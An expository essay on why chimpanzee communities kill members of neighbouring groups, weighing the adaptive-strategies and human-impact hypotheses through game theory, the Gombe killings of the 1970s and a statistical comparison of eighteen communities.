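# Why chimpanzee groups kill their neighbours, and when trained agents turn aggressive

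## The two explanations and the logic of a cheap attack

Chimpanzees live in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa, in communities that each hold a territory. Field researchers have known since the 1970s that the males of a community sometimes join together and kill a member of a neighbouring one, and they have argued about why for almost as long. Some think the killing is an evolved response to opportunities for gain at little risk to the attackers. Others think people caused most of it by feeding the chimpanzees, cutting down their forest or crowding them together.

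### Communities, parties and patrols

*Correlates of individual participation in boundary patrols by male chimpanzees* (Massaro, Gilby and colleagues, 2022) puts the median community in the long-term studies at about 42 members, about eight of them males aged twelve or over. The whole community rarely gathers in one place. Its members travel in parties, temporary subgroups that change in size and membership through the day with the food supply, so a male may have ten companions in the morning and none in the afternoon. Males almost always stay for life in the community where they were born, while females usually move to another at adolescence.

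Neighbouring communities meet less often than chance would suggest, evidently because they avoid each other. *Violent Cousins* (Wilson and Glowacki, 2017) compares recorded encounter rates at two sites with those predicted by a "gas model", which treats parties like molecules drifting at random. For Kanyawara, a community in Uganda, the model predicted 2.4 encounters a month and observers recorded 0.67. For Kasekela, the main study community at Gombe in Tanzania, it predicted 3.2 and observers recorded 0.94. In most encounters, the parties shout at each other from hundreds of metres apart. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chimpanzee Raiding*, the two sides came into view in only 27% of encounters, and 0.4% of all encounters involved lethal aggression.

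Sometimes, though, males go looking for their neighbours. On a border patrol, a mostly male party travels to the edge of its range, quietly and often in single file, stopping to listen and to inspect dung, nests and discarded food. Massaro and colleagues found 180 patrols in thirty years of Kasekela records. The median patrol had eight adult males and lasted about an hour and a half. The animals fed for about 6.5 minutes per hour on patrol, compared with 17 on other trips to the outskirts, so patrols are probably not foraging trips that strayed too far.

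The outcome of a meeting depends mostly on how many males each side has. When both sides have many, they may have a "battle" of charges and displays, which seldom kills anyone. Most deaths occur when many males find one stranger. Some attackers hold the victim down while others bite and beat it. The median ratio of attackers to victims is 8 to 1. *Chimpanzee Raiding* contains no reports of major injuries to attackers.

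### Two hypotheses and what each predicts

According to the adaptive strategies hypothesis, killing is an evolved tactic that on average raises the killers' reproductive success by winning them land, food or mates. If so, killing should occur at many sites, including those that people have barely disturbed. The attackers should mostly be males and the victims mostly outsiders, and attacks should happen when the attackers face little risk. Killing should be more frequent where communities have more males or live more densely, since both affect how often an opportunity arises and how much is at stake. Successful killers should also gain something that helps them have more offspring.

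The human impact hypothesis holds that human activity caused most of the recorded killing. Researchers at some sites provisioned the chimpanzees, feeding them regularly to watch them at close range. Farming and logging force communities into less space, and poaching or human disease can kill so many of a community's males that it is left open to attack. If the hypothesis is right, sites with more disturbance should have more killing, and sites where people have left the chimpanzees alone should have little or none.

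The two positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Margaret Power, the best-known early advocate of the human impact view, argued that feeding at Gombe created the atmosphere of an acute food crisis, which may have made it adaptive to exclude others from food. Wrangham (2010), in *Chimpanzee violence is a serious topic*, pointed out that Power compared this crisis to overpopulation and natural disaster. That comparison implies that chimpanzees would also turn violent under some natural conditions, and Power offered no theory of why they should. R. Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist and a leading critic of the adaptive view, also concedes a good deal, accepting in *Born to Live* that chimpanzees are capable of war and have sometimes waged it.

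The two explanations disagree about whether the ordinary conditions of chimpanzee life are enough to cause killing, or whether it takes a crisis caused by people. Both could be partly right, since selection may have shaped a tendency to kill in response to crowding, and people may have caused the crowding. A strong link between human disturbance and killing would therefore not refute the adaptive view, because disturbance might trigger an evolved response. Finding no link, however, would seriously weaken the human impact view.

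In biology, a strategy is a rule that ties behaviour to circumstances. Selection can shape that rule through its effects on survival and reproduction, even if no animal understands those effects. A male who advances when he has many companions and falls silent when he has few is following a strategy, whether or not he foresees anything. One Kasekela male, known as PX, had been effectively castrated by an injury at a young age. Massaro and colleagues found him on 78% of patrols, a higher rate than that of some males who reached the top rank and sired many offspring. PX had no future offspring of his own to fight for, but a general inclination to go along when the other males head for the border would be enough to explain his record.

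### The Hawk-Dove game

The standard tool for explaining why selection would favour attacking only when it is safe is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s. Two animals contest a prize. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a "dove" displays and withdraws if the other attacks. Suppose the prize adds 4 units of fitness (an animal's expected contribution of offspring to later generations) and an injury subtracts 20. Two evenly matched hawks each win half the time and are injured half the time, so each averages (4 − 20)/2 = −8. Two doves each average half the prize, or 2.

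| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −8 | 4 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 4 − 12p and a dove averages 2 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 0.2. Hawks do better and spread when their share is below that, and doves do when it is above, so the population settles at 20% hawks. This share equals the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury. The population could equally consist of animals that each play hawk one time in five. When the loss from an injury far outweighs the value of the prize, most contests between equals should end without a serious fight, which fits the shouting matches and charging displays between large parties.

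If one side is much stronger and both sides know it, the rule "attack when many, retreat when few" can be stable. The larger side might win nearly every fight with an expected harm of only 0.5, while the smaller side could expect close to the full 20. In a population that follows the rule, the larger side gets 4 by attacking and would get 2 by merely displaying. The smaller side gets 0 by retreating and would get something near −20 by standing its ground. Neither side can do better by departing from the rule, so a different rule cannot spread when it is rare.

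The perverse rule "attack when few, retreat when many" is unstable because the larger side loses so little by fighting. If both sides lost the same 20 to injury and were equally likely to win, even this rule would be stable, because any agreed signal that settles the contest saves both sides from a ruinous fight. But when the larger side loses only 0.5 by fighting, a large party that stands up to a small attacker gains about 3.5, whereas it would gain nothing by retreating.

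The game explains why large parties advance and small ones flee, but not why the large party then chases down and kills a fleeing chimpanzee. In the game's stable state, the smaller side always leaves, so nobody dies.

### Killing where chasing would do

In *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999), the primatologist Richard Wrangham presented the imbalance-of-power hypothesis as the main adaptive explanation of why certain species, including chimpanzees and wolves, kill adults in neighbouring groups. The hypothesis requires three conditions. First, neighbouring groups are hostile because they compete for land, food or mates. Second, parties vary in size, so several allies occasionally meet a lone rival. Third, killing has a benefit that chasing does not, which is that it leaves the rival group weaker at the next meeting. Male chimpanzees do not move between communities, so a community that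 loses a male has to wait for another to be born and grow up.

In the game, chasing the lone rival away already wins the prize at almost no risk. Attackers who catch and kill it lose an expected 0.5 units, so killing is worthwhile if it brings a further gain of more than 0.5. Between evenly matched fighters, the expected loss from injury is 10, and removing one opponent would have to be worth more than that. The argument therefore depends far more on small losses to the attackers than on large gains. *Chimpanzee Raiding* reports that Manson and Wrangham stressed this in the 1991 paper that first developed the idea, since they knew of only one confirmed and one suspected case in which raiding had wiped out a whole community. The argument would also explain why many territorial primates do not kill, because without big swings in party size they seldom get a rival at such a disadvantage.

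Two critics, Sussman and Marshack, asked whether a larger group should then kill every weak individual it meets. Wrangham replied that lone males mostly meet parties from their own community, where the hostility that the hypothesis requires is missing. This is a fair reply for the ordinary case, but chimpanzees also kill members of their own community. Wilson and Glowacki report that in M-group at Mahale in Tanzania, such killings caused 13 of 130 recorded deaths, while attacks by neighbours caused 5. A hypothesis that makes hostility between communities a condition of killing cannot explain those cases on its own, and Wrangham agrees that it does not capture all violence.

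Attacks on adult females are also hard to explain as a way to weaken a rival coalition, because females are potential mates and killing one removes no male from the coalition. These attacks make more sense as a way to reduce competition for food, either directly or by frightening survivors away from the border. At Taï, small parties have sometimes attacked larger ones, perhaps because a shortage of fertile females raised the value of winning. This is consistent with weighing risks against benefits, since a large enough benefit can justify a greater risk, but it counts against the narrower claim that chimpanzees attack only when the risk is low. After the split at Ngogo, in Uganda, a smaller group attacked a larger one, which also counts against that claim.

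### Counting rivals by ear

Researchers have tested whether chimpanzees weigh numbers by playing a strange male's pant-hoot, a loud call that carries over long distances, through a loudspeaker to parties in the forest. The number of apparent intruders is always one, while the number of listeners varies. Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022) review these experiments in *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* and report that only parties with at least three adult males approached the speaker. In another set of playbacks, parties with three or more males called back and those with fewer kept quiet. A few bold individuals do not seem to have driven the pattern, since Wrangham notes that in one of the studies all seven adult males responded equally strongly.

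To turn such data into a threshold, Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002) borrowed a model of human combat, Lanchester's "square law", in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes two extremes of battle. In a series of one-on-one duels, spare members of the larger side stand idle and individual skill matters most. The square law applies to the other extreme, where several fighters can attack one opponent at once and larger numbers give a disproportionate advantage. Each side loses members at a rate proportional to the number of enemies who can strike, so a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its size. The ratio of strengths is therefore 9 to 4 when three fight two, and 64 to 1 when eight fight one.

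The model matched the chimpanzees' willingness to enter a contest in the playbacks. It also predicted that, with several individuals on each side, chimpanzees should enter only if they outnumber their opponents by at least 1.5 to 1. By the square law, that ratio gives them a little over twice the fighting strength.

That figure deserves some caution because it is a model's prediction for many against many, drawn from experiments that simulated a lone intruder. Lemoine and colleagues treat the single-caller results as support for the 1.5 ratio. This seems generous, because they report that two males who heard one stranger did not approach, despite their 2 to 1 advantage. Perhaps males can tell little from one voice about how many silent companions the caller has. The exact threshold therefore doesn't look solid, though the sensitivity to numbers does.

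Real encounters are consistent with the loudspeaker experiments. *Ecological and social factors affect the occurrence and outcomes of intergroup encounters* reports that chimpanzees at Kanyawara were more likely to answer foreign calls, and to travel towards them, when their party had more males. Fruit near the border affected when the communities met, but chimpanzees called back and approached less when measures of the food and mates at stake were higher. This is hard to reconcile with the simple picture of a quarrel over a fruit tree that gets out of hand, though it is compatible with a longer-term contest over land.

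Chimpanzees may also make an effort to locate their rivals. *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2023) used three years of simultaneous observations of two neighbouring communities at Taï to test whether chimpanzees use hills near the border as listening posts. Chimpanzees that climbed such a hill stopped to rest on 58% of occasions when heading towards the border and on 25% when heading back to the centre. Their movements afterwards were consistent with low-risk engagement with the neighbours. Contrary to one prediction, smaller parties were no more likely to stop than larger ones. The difference in resting could come from a habit of resting quietly on high ground near danger, which wouldn't require much foresight, but the later movements suggest that the chimpanzees use what they hear.

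### Who pays for the patrol

A party, treated so far as a single player, is a set of males, each with his own interests. This creates what economists call a free-rider problem. Land won from neighbours feeds everyone in the community, but only the males who go on patrol give up time, energy and other opportunities and face some danger, as Watts and Mitani describe in *Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees*. A male who stays behind still gets his share of the food. Selection ought then to favour staying behind, and if every male did so there would be no patrols and eventually no territory.

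One proposed solution to the free-rider problem is that some males gain more than others. *Leaders of war* reviews a version of the Hawk-Dove game in which leaders decide whether their group fights. In this model, leaders are most likely to start escalated fights when they take an unusually large share of the reward or an unusually small share of the risk. The evidence for such differences among chimpanzees is mixed. At Ngogo, males with more offspring and higher rank patrolled more, and males patrolled more when the community had fewer males. But the average male joined 33% of patrols, a high rate if males are expected to shirk, and some males without offspring patrolled often.

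The Kasekela results are worse for the theory. Over thirty years, the 23 males in the study by Massaro and colleagues joined 74.5% of patrols on average, and none joined fewer than half. Current and former alpha males, who have the most offspring to feed, joined 75%, compared with 70% for males who never became alpha, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Massaro and colleagues favour an explanation called group augmentation. If every male lives longer and breeds better in a larger community, he gains by helping to raise future defenders, even when they are not his own sons. He may also lose little by taking part, since a large party runs little risk and a male who drops out at the border is probably less safe than one who stays with the others. The low risk that makes an attack worthwhile would then also weaken the temptation to leave it to someone else. This is plausible,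 but how often observers saw a male at all was among the best predictors of how often he patrolled, so part of the high turnout may just be sociability.

Friendship also seems to affect whether chimpanzees join in. In almost 500 vocal and physical clashes with neighbours at Taï, chimpanzees tended to take part when their close bond partners did, according to the Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzee friends fight together to battle rivals*. The underlying study, *Group-level cooperation in chimpanzees is shaped by strong social ties*, counted only encounters in which at least one member of the community approached and engaged, so it is better evidence of who follows than of why the first chimpanzee acts.

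### Paying, evolving and being inevitable

Three claims are often made together in this debate, and each needs its own evidence. One is that killing benefits the killers now, leaving them with more land, food or offspring than they would otherwise have had. Because chimpanzees breed slowly, researchers have to measure what happens for years after attacks to test this claim.

"Selection favoured killing" means that ancestors with a heritable inclination to attack under these conditions left more descendants than those without it. A benefit today is evidence for this but does not prove it, since a new behaviour can be beneficial the first time an animal tries it. A tendency that spread because it was beneficial in unbroken forest may also stop being beneficial once fields surround the territory, but it will not disappear immediately.

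Neither explanation implies that killing is inevitable. Critics have often read Wrangham's work as saying that it is, but he calls the step from a biological basis to inevitability a "deterministic fallacy" and says that he looks forward to the discovery of peaceful association between neighbouring communities. In the adaptive account, killing depends on circumstances. If food were plentiful enough for males to travel in large parties all year, a party would seldom find a neighbour alone, and the same inherited tendency would lead mostly to noisy encounters rather than killings.

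## Gombe in the 1970s: killings among chimpanzees that people had fed

Chimpanzees got their reputation for killing neighbours at Gombe, where Jane Goodall began the first long-term study of wild chimpanzees in 1960. The Kasekela community and a smaller one to its south, Kahama, had been a single community until a few years before the killings. Between 1974 and 1977, Kasekela males attacked Kahama until it no longer existed. Both sides of the debate treat Gombe as their classic example because the attacks began after people had been giving these chimpanzees bananas for a decade.

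### The banana station

Goodall's team began putting out bananas in 1963, and large crowds of chimpanzees gathered and stayed. *The Social and Reproductive Behavior of Male Chimpanzees in Gombe National Park* (Feldblum, 2017) describes how the researchers spent the late 1960s trying to hand out less food while keeping the chimpanzees coming back. From August 1967 they locked the bananas in 19 metal and concrete boxes, spaced widely so that no animal could control them all. They opened the boxes by underground wires about every other day, on days the chimpanzees could not predict. From July 1968 they fed only parties of six or fewer that had arrived within the last 15 minutes, so each animal got a meal about once every ten days. In June 1969 they moved the boxes into a covered trench. Some feeding continued until 2000.

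Wrangham, then a doctoral student, reported in 1974 that feeding the chimpanzees bananas had increased aggression around the station. Fights there became rarer as the feeding rules became stricter. So the bananas made these chimpanzees fight each other more, at least while they were waiting to be fed.

By 1966 the researchers had noticed that some of the 19 known males spent more time north of the station and others south of it. In 1971 the two groups began to avoid each other. Anne Pusey, then a student there, recalls in Duke University's *How Infighting Turns Toxic for Chimpanzees* (2018) that the northern males would climb trees and scream when they heard the southern ones coming. By the end of 1972 the southern males had stopped visiting the station, and in 1973 the researchers began to treat the groups as separate communities, Kasekela in the north and Kahama in the south. At the time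 of the split, Kasekela had eight adult males and Kahama had six, one of them crippled and one old, plus an adolescent called Sniff.

### The attacks and the missing bodies

On 7 January 1974 two Tanzanian field assistants, Hilali Matama and Yassini Selemani, followed a Kasekela patrol deep into Kahama's range, according to *Chimpanzee Intergroup Conflict* on Curt Busse's website. The patrol surprised a Kahama male, Godi, who was feeding in a tree. He jumped down and ran, but a male called Humphrey caught his leg, threw him to the ground and pinned him while the others beat and bit him for ten minutes. Godi could still stand when they left, but nobody saw him again.

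Seven weeks later three Kasekela males and a sterile female, Gigi, caught another male, Dé. Two of his companions called and displayed nearby but did not rescue him. The attack lasted twenty minutes. Two months later an observer found Dé alone and emaciated, with an open gash in his thigh, and after that he disappeared too. The third known victim, in February 1975, was Goliath, an old male who had held the top rank when Goodall arrived. Five months earlier he had fed peacefully with three of the males who attacked him.

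| Kahama member | Evidence of death |
|---|---|
| Hugh | Disappeared at the end of 1972, before the first known attack |
| Godi | Observers watched the attack and never saw him again |
| Dé | Observers watched the attack, found him badly wasted two months later, then lost him |
| Goliath | Observers watched the attack, and intensive searches failed to find him |
| Madam Bee, an adult female | Died of her wounds four days after a gang attack in August 1975 |
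| Charlie and Sniff | Ferguson counts both as certain or very likely killings |
| Willy Wally | Disappeared by 1977 |

The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the usual summary, that Kasekela killed all the Kahama males. Ferguson applies a strict standard and counts only the deaths of Charlie and Sniff as certain or very likely killings of adult males in these years. But males stay in their community for life, so one who vanishes after such a beating has probably died of it. Godi, Dé and Goliath were therefore very likely killed too. The evidence that Willy Wally was killed is much weaker, and there is little reason to count Hugh.

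The attacks fit the imbalance-of-power account fairly well. In the spring of 1974 the Kahama males were mostly travelling alone, which made them easy to catch. When three Kasekela males met all four surviving Kahama males later that year, both sides displayed and the Kasekela party retreated. The attack on Goliath is harder to explain, because he was too old to be much of a rival for females and losing him can't have weakened Kahama by much.

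### Why the community split

Some researchers suspected that the chimpanzees had never been one community. The bananas may have led two neighbouring communities to tolerate each other until the food became harder to get. In that case, the killings would be ordinary hostility between neighbours, which the feeding had interrupted rather than caused.

Feldblum, Manfredi and colleagues (2018), in *The timing and causes of a unique chimpanzee community fission*, tested this idea with the station's old records. They measured friendship by which males arrived together, since everyone came for the bananas and time spent together at the station would have been a poor measure. In an earlier version of the study, in Feldblum's thesis, two males count as companions on a given day if they arrived within five minutes of each other from roughly the same direction.

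He then measured how far the males had divided into cliques, using a quantity called modularity. Modularity is the share of all joint arrivals that fall within cliques, minus the share expected by chance. If 80% of joint arrivals were within cliques and chance predicted 50%, modularity would be 0.3. A computer searches for the division of the males that gives the highest modularity.

Modularity stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12 until the end of 1970. Over the next three half-years it rose to 0.16, 0.27 and 0.39. From early 1971 the cliques also matched the later communities, which they had done in only one of the seven earlier periods. Records of the males' movements, collected away from the station, show a similar change. In late 1970, males who later belonged to the same community ranged only about 45 metres closer to each other than to the rest. Two years later the difference was 1.6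 kilometres.

The males mixed freely at first and then separated, although those who ended up together had already slightly preferred each other's company. This is good evidence for a real fission, the permanent division of one community into two, because two communities that merely shared a feeding site should have looked separate all along. The evidence would be stronger if the records went back to before 1963, since by 1967 several years of feeding on bananas together could have blended two groups quite thoroughly. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* still calls Gombe a "suspected fission event".

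Feldblum looked for a cause among events that coincided with the start of the separation in early 1971. A struggle over rank fits better than the death of a male named Leakey in October 1970, because Leakey had not been an important link between the others. Humphrey, who became the top male in 1971, could intimidate any other male one on one, but he avoided Charlie and Hugh, two southern males who were probably brothers, when they were together. Fertile females were also unusually scarce in the first half of 1971, with 14 adult males for each adult female who was neither pregnant nor still infertile after a birth. That ratio soon fell while the males went on separating, so the scarcity can't have been the only cause.

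Of the possible causes, changes to the feeding rules fit the evidence worst. The last major change came in June 1969, a year and a half before the separation began, and attendance at the station did not drop afterwards. This counts against the idea that the rules triggered the split, but it is little evidence against slower effects. The chimpanzees were fed bananas throughout the study period, so Feldblum could compare different feeding regimes but could not compare feeding with no feeding. He told Duke University that no single cause could be established from the only such split anyone had seen. University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) has since described a second, at Ngogo, where researchers never fed the chimpanzees.

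### Power's argument from frustration

Power (1991) makes the fullest case that feeding the chimpanzees bananas led to the killings, in *The Egalitarians, Human and Chimpanzee*. The primatologist Moore (1992) lays out Power's reasoning in his review, *The Egalitarians*, and takes it more seriously than most of his colleagues did.

Power compared undisturbed chimpanzees to human foragers who eat food soon after finding it and own very little. Such people have no chiefs, and they settle quarrels by moving apart for a while. She thought undisturbed chimpanzees lived in the same way, in open groups without fixed borders. She argued that feeding them would do no great harm in itself, since a heap of bananas is like a tree in heavy fruit to a chimpanzee, but that having to wait until people chose to give them food frustrated them and made them aggressive. At Gombe the chimpanzees could smell bananas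 in boxes that only people could open, and at Mahale people handed out sugarcane one piece at a time.

Aggression near the station then became habitual. Chimpanzees lost the social skills they needed to meet relative strangers peacefully, so they stopped moving freely between groups. Females could still transfer, because their sexual swellings made other groups accept them, but males stayed where they were. The communities became closed and hostile, and then went to war with each other.

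Moore found the step from frustration to aggression interesting and thought that behavioural ecologists neglected such psychological processes. But if restricted feeding made the chimpanzees violent, fighting at the station should have increased when the restrictions began, and it decreased. Power could reply that the chimpanzees took their frustration out elsewhere. Counts of fights at the station neither support that nor rule it out.

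Power's picture of peaceful chimpanzees before the restrictions is also doubtful. Wilson (2021), in *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, points out that the Gombe station stood near the middle of the community's range, where observers were unlikely to see a meeting with neighbours. At Mahale the sugarcane happened to grow in the border area between two groups, and Toshisada Nishida, who led the research there, worked out much sooner that chimpanzees lived in closed groups. Ferguson objects that some of the early reports are quite specific. They describe known Gombe males in the middle of another group's range, and separate groups in Uganda's Budongo Forest that shared a rich food source and then went home. These reports deserve more weight than Power's critics usually give them, but researchers at Gombe needed over a decade to establish where communities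 began and ended.

Power also had to explain why frustration should produce such an elaborate response. She proposed that aggression, hierarchy and cannibalism are dormant safeguards against famine that save the species by making life in the group so unpleasant that some members leave and find empty habitat. Moore objected that selection does not generally work for the good of the species. A tendency that harms the animals that have it will usually die out, even if it would benefit the species. This objection undermines her explanation of where the violence comes from, but not her criticism of Gombe.

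### Behaviour at sites without bananas

According to Power, restricted feeding caused constant striving for rank, fierce territoriality, closed communities, males never leaving the community they were born in, males rather than females starting most matings, infanticide, cannibalism and killing between communities.

Several of these behaviours also occur at sites where nobody has fed the chimpanzees. Researchers in the Taï forest recorded 29 territorial fights in 29 months, and Moore complained that Power's book did not mention the site. At Mount Assirik in Senegal, chimpanzees attacked a group of former captives at night so often that the people releasing them had to close the project. These raids are an imperfect example because people had put the victims there. Researchers also attributed the death of an adult male at Assirik to other chimpanzees. In 1967, an observer at Budongo saw chimpanzees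 eat an infant. Observers at Ngogo and Kanyawara, in Uganda's Kibale forest, later recorded killings of adult males from other communities. Ferguson accepts seven of these killings as certain or very likely.

The evidence on mating is too limited to settle the question. Power relied on a report that males started only about a quarter of copulations in a wild group in Guinea, but the observers had seen only about ten copulations.

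Few researchers now defend Power. Behavioral Scientist's *War for Peace Among Wild Chimpanzees* accuses her and later sceptics of ignoring a large amount of data. This is a little unfair to Power, who wrote in 1991, before most of the data existed. Moore more carefully gave "long odds" to the idea that frustration shaped the violence at Gombe and Mahale, but he thought it too early to reject, partly because chimpanzee societies may differ a good deal from place to place.

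### Ferguson on Gombe and the missing males of Mahale

Ferguson accepts Power's explanation about frustration and adds a more concrete motive. He argues that the restrictions caused a serious food shortage, citing a sharp fall in body weights. In 1971 the researchers also began feeding the southern males every time they appeared, hoping to win them back, while Kasekela males waited about a week for a bunch of bananas. Ferguson thinks this gave the Kasekela males good reason to be hostile to their southern rivals.

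The order of events is a problem for this explanation. The researchers favoured the southern males because they were already staying away, so the favouritism can't have started the separation, though it may well have made it more bitter. The southern males had also stopped coming for bananas more than a year before the attack on Godi. The Kasekela males were also violent towards chimpanzees who had no part in the quarrel. In 1971 some of them attacked a female and ate her infant. She was not used to people, so she had probably never visited the station. A food shortage is a better explanation than a grudge, since hungry males have more to gain from a neighbour's land. But under the adaptive account, too, attacks should become more likely when land becomes more valuable.

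Events after the war give Ferguson some further support. Kasekela took over Kahama's land but soon lost some of it. From 1978 the large Kalande community pushed north into the area, and Kasekela's males avoided the newcomers in fear. Ferguson notes that the bananas seem to have attracted Kalande too.

The other early case is Mahale, which Ferguson places about 60 kilometres further south. From 1970 the adult males of K-group disappeared one after another, and by 1982 only one remained. The larger M-group took over K-group's land and some of its females. Researchers at first attached little importance to the disappearances, but after hearing about Gombe they reinterpreted them as possible killings by M-group. Ferguson complains that many later authors report the extermination of K-group as a fact.

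No observer recorded the killing of a K-group male at Mahale, and over twelve years some of the males would have died of age or disease anyway. In one attack that Nishida did describe, K-group's top male severely beat a male from M-group. Still, nearly all of the K-group males must have died, and it is suspicious that the group lost almost every adult male while a larger neighbour moved in. It is reasonable to guess that several were killed. But Mahale is not independent confirmation of Gombe, because the researchers interpreted the disappearances in the light of Gombe, and because the sugarcane had drawn M-group into K-group's land.

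### How much feeding can explain

Besides feeding the chimpanzees at Gombe, people may have crowded them. Bygott, who watched the community divide, suggested that farms outside the park had pushed more chimpanzees into it. His colleagues thought that crowding might explain more hostility between communities but not the severity of the three attacks. Nobody can now separate the effects of bananas, crowding, rank and the shortage of females, because the evidence comes from one community that divided once. Without the bananas, the Kasekela males might have killed later, killed fewer chimpanzees, or not killed these neighbours at all.

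Feeding does much less to explain how they killed. A chimpanzee doesn't learn to patrol a border or attack in a gang by waiting beside a locked box. Chimpanzees do seem to learn some of this behaviour. Goblin, an adolescent, apparently stayed out of the way when the adults attacked Godi, but a year later he ran in repeatedly to hit Goliath, and by then he had also learned to keep quiet on patrol. Ferguson thinks chimpanzees could pass on such behaviour as a tradition, with no inherited bias towards killing. He may be right that learning matters a great deal, but a tradition that began with the feeding at Gombe could not have reached the chimpanzees of Kibale, who also kill in gangs.

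## Eighteen communities compared: does human disturbance predict killing?

We can't tell from Gombe alone how much the bananas mattered, because we can't observe the same community without them. The next best option is to compare many communities that people have disturbed to different degrees. *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) does this with records from all the major studies of chimpanzees and bonobos, a closely related ape (*Pan* is the genus that contains both). The data cover 18 chimpanzee communities over a total of 426 study years and four bonobo communities over 92.

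The study sorts the chimpanzee killings by the strength of the evidence. In 58 cases, observers saw the attack. In another 41, researchers inferred a killing from strong evidence, such as a body with many bite wounds. The remaining 53 cases, which include the missing males of Mahale, are only suspected killings, for example when a healthy chimpanzee vanished. The main analysis leaves out the suspected cases. The other 99 killings amount to about one every four years per community. Among bonobos, there was one suspected killing and none observed or inferred.

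### Six variables and sixteen models

Three variables represent the human impact hypothesis: whether researchers had regularly fed the community, the size of the park or reserve, and a disturbance score. Size is included on the assumption that people disturb animals more in a small reserve. The disturbance score, which ranges from 5 to 20, is the sum of five ratings from 1 to 4 for damage to the habitat, harassment by people, hunting, how used to people the chimpanzees were when the study began, and whether large predators had disappeared. The directors of each site rated it independently.

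The adaptive strategies hypothesis is also tested with three variables. If it is correct, killing should increase with the number of males aged twelve or over and with population density. The third variable is whether a community belonged to the eastern or the western branch of the species, since selection may have favoured violence more strongly in one than in the other.

They then fitted 16 statistical models to the number of killings in each community, allowing for how long researchers had watched it. Seven models used some combination of the adaptive variables, seven used some combination of the human impact variables, one used all six variables and one used none. They scored each model on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for each additional variable, because even a useless variable will improve the fit a little.

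| Variables in the model | Points behind the best model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Males, density | 0 | 0.40 |
| Males, branch | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Males, density, branch | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| Males | 3.4 | 0.07 |
| Feeding, protected area, disturbance | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| All six | 10 | 0.00 |
| None | 34 | 0.00 |

A model's weight is the probability that it is the best of the 16, and the weights add up to 1. A model Δ points behind the best one has e^(−Δ/2) times the best model's weight. The best model's weight is 0.40 and e^(−1.9) is about 0.15, so the human impact model's weight is about 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06. The data support the best model 6.8 times as strongly as the human impact model (an evidence ratio of 0.40/0.059, using the unrounded weight).

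A ratio of 6.8 is moderate evidence. But the human impact hypothesis does worse than the ratio suggests, because its model fits the data largely through effects opposite to those the hypothesis predicts. In that model, communities that researchers had fed killed at about a quarter of the rate of the others (e^(−1.4) = 0.25), and each extra point of disturbance cut the rate by almost half. Only protected area had the predicted effect, with fewer killings in larger reserves. A model with protected area alone is 24 points behind the best one. Most of that gap closes only when the model adds feeding and disturbance, the two effects that run against the hypothesis.

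### How much difference males and density make

In models of this kind, each variable multiplies the expected number of killings. Averaging the estimates from all 16 models, weighted by each model's support, gives 0.073 for each additional male. Ten more males therefore multiply the expected number by e^(0.73), or about 2.1. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, is 1.7 to 2.5. Each additional chimpanzee per square kilometre raises the expected number by about 12%, but the interval for that estimate runs from almost nothing to 25%.

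For a community with ten males and three chimpanzees per square kilometre, the best model predicts about one killing every nine years. With twenty males, it predicts about one every four years. Doubling the number of males would have roughly this effect even if each male were no more dangerous in the larger community. The result therefore fits the idea that males in large communities can attack more safely, but doesn't establish it.

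The averaged estimates for human impact count a variable's effect as zero in every model that omits it. Disturbance has an estimate of −0.63 in the human impact model, which has a weight of 0.06, and the other models that include disturbance have practically no weight. Multiplying −0.63 by 0.06 gives −0.038, which matches the reported average. The average is close to zero mainly because the models that include disturbance had little support, so it is not a precise measurement showing that disturbance has no effect.

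The list of models also has a gap. Only the model with all six variables combines a human impact variable with an adaptive one, so no smaller model tests whether feeding makes a difference among communities with similar numbers of males. In the six-variable model it seems to, with fed communities killing at 3.7 times the rate of otherwise similar ones. That figure is unreliable, because 18 communities are far too few for a model of that size, and the estimated difference between eastern and western chimpanzees even changes direction in it. Still, comparing two separate sets of variables is a poor way to test whether selection produced a tendency to kill that people sometimes set off.

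### Results that depend on a few communities

Ngogo, in Uganda, had both the highest rate of killing and unusually many males. Leaving it out barely changed the averaged estimates, but the interval for the number of males then included zero, and only density still had a clear effect. Adding the suspected killings left the number of males as the only variable with a clear effect. Adding the bonobos, two of whose communities live at high density without killing anyone, did the same. The suspected killings also changed the estimate for feeding from negative to positive, though its interval still included zero.

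The evidence that killing increases with the number of males, or with density, is therefore somewhat fragile. The results for human impact are more consistent, since none of those variables had a clear effect in any version of the analysis. The data also showed no increase in killing over five decades, after allowing for the growing number of communities under observation. One might expect an increase if growing human pressure were causing the killing.

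Individual sites also suggest that human disturbance does not predict killing. Nobody ever fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo, and people have disturbed them relatively little. At Goualougo, in Congo, the least disturbed site, researchers suspected the study community of one killing and inferred that outsiders had killed one of its members. There were no killings at Bossou, in Guinea, the site that people have changed most.

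Bossou, however, is weaker evidence than it looks, because its chimpanzees are a small, isolated population with no neighbours to kill. Fongoli, a dry savannah site in Senegal, may have a similar problem, because a road, a settlement and a river seem to cut its chimpanzees off from others. If farms and roads leave a community without neighbours, heavy disturbance could coincide with few killings between communities even if milder disturbance provokes them. A single disturbance score that rises steadily from 5 to 20 would not reveal this pattern.

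### Who attacks and who dies

Males made up 92% of the attackers in the killings and 73% of the victims. Females joined males in attacking grown victims in three cases. In the eight cases where females acted without males, they killed only young infants.

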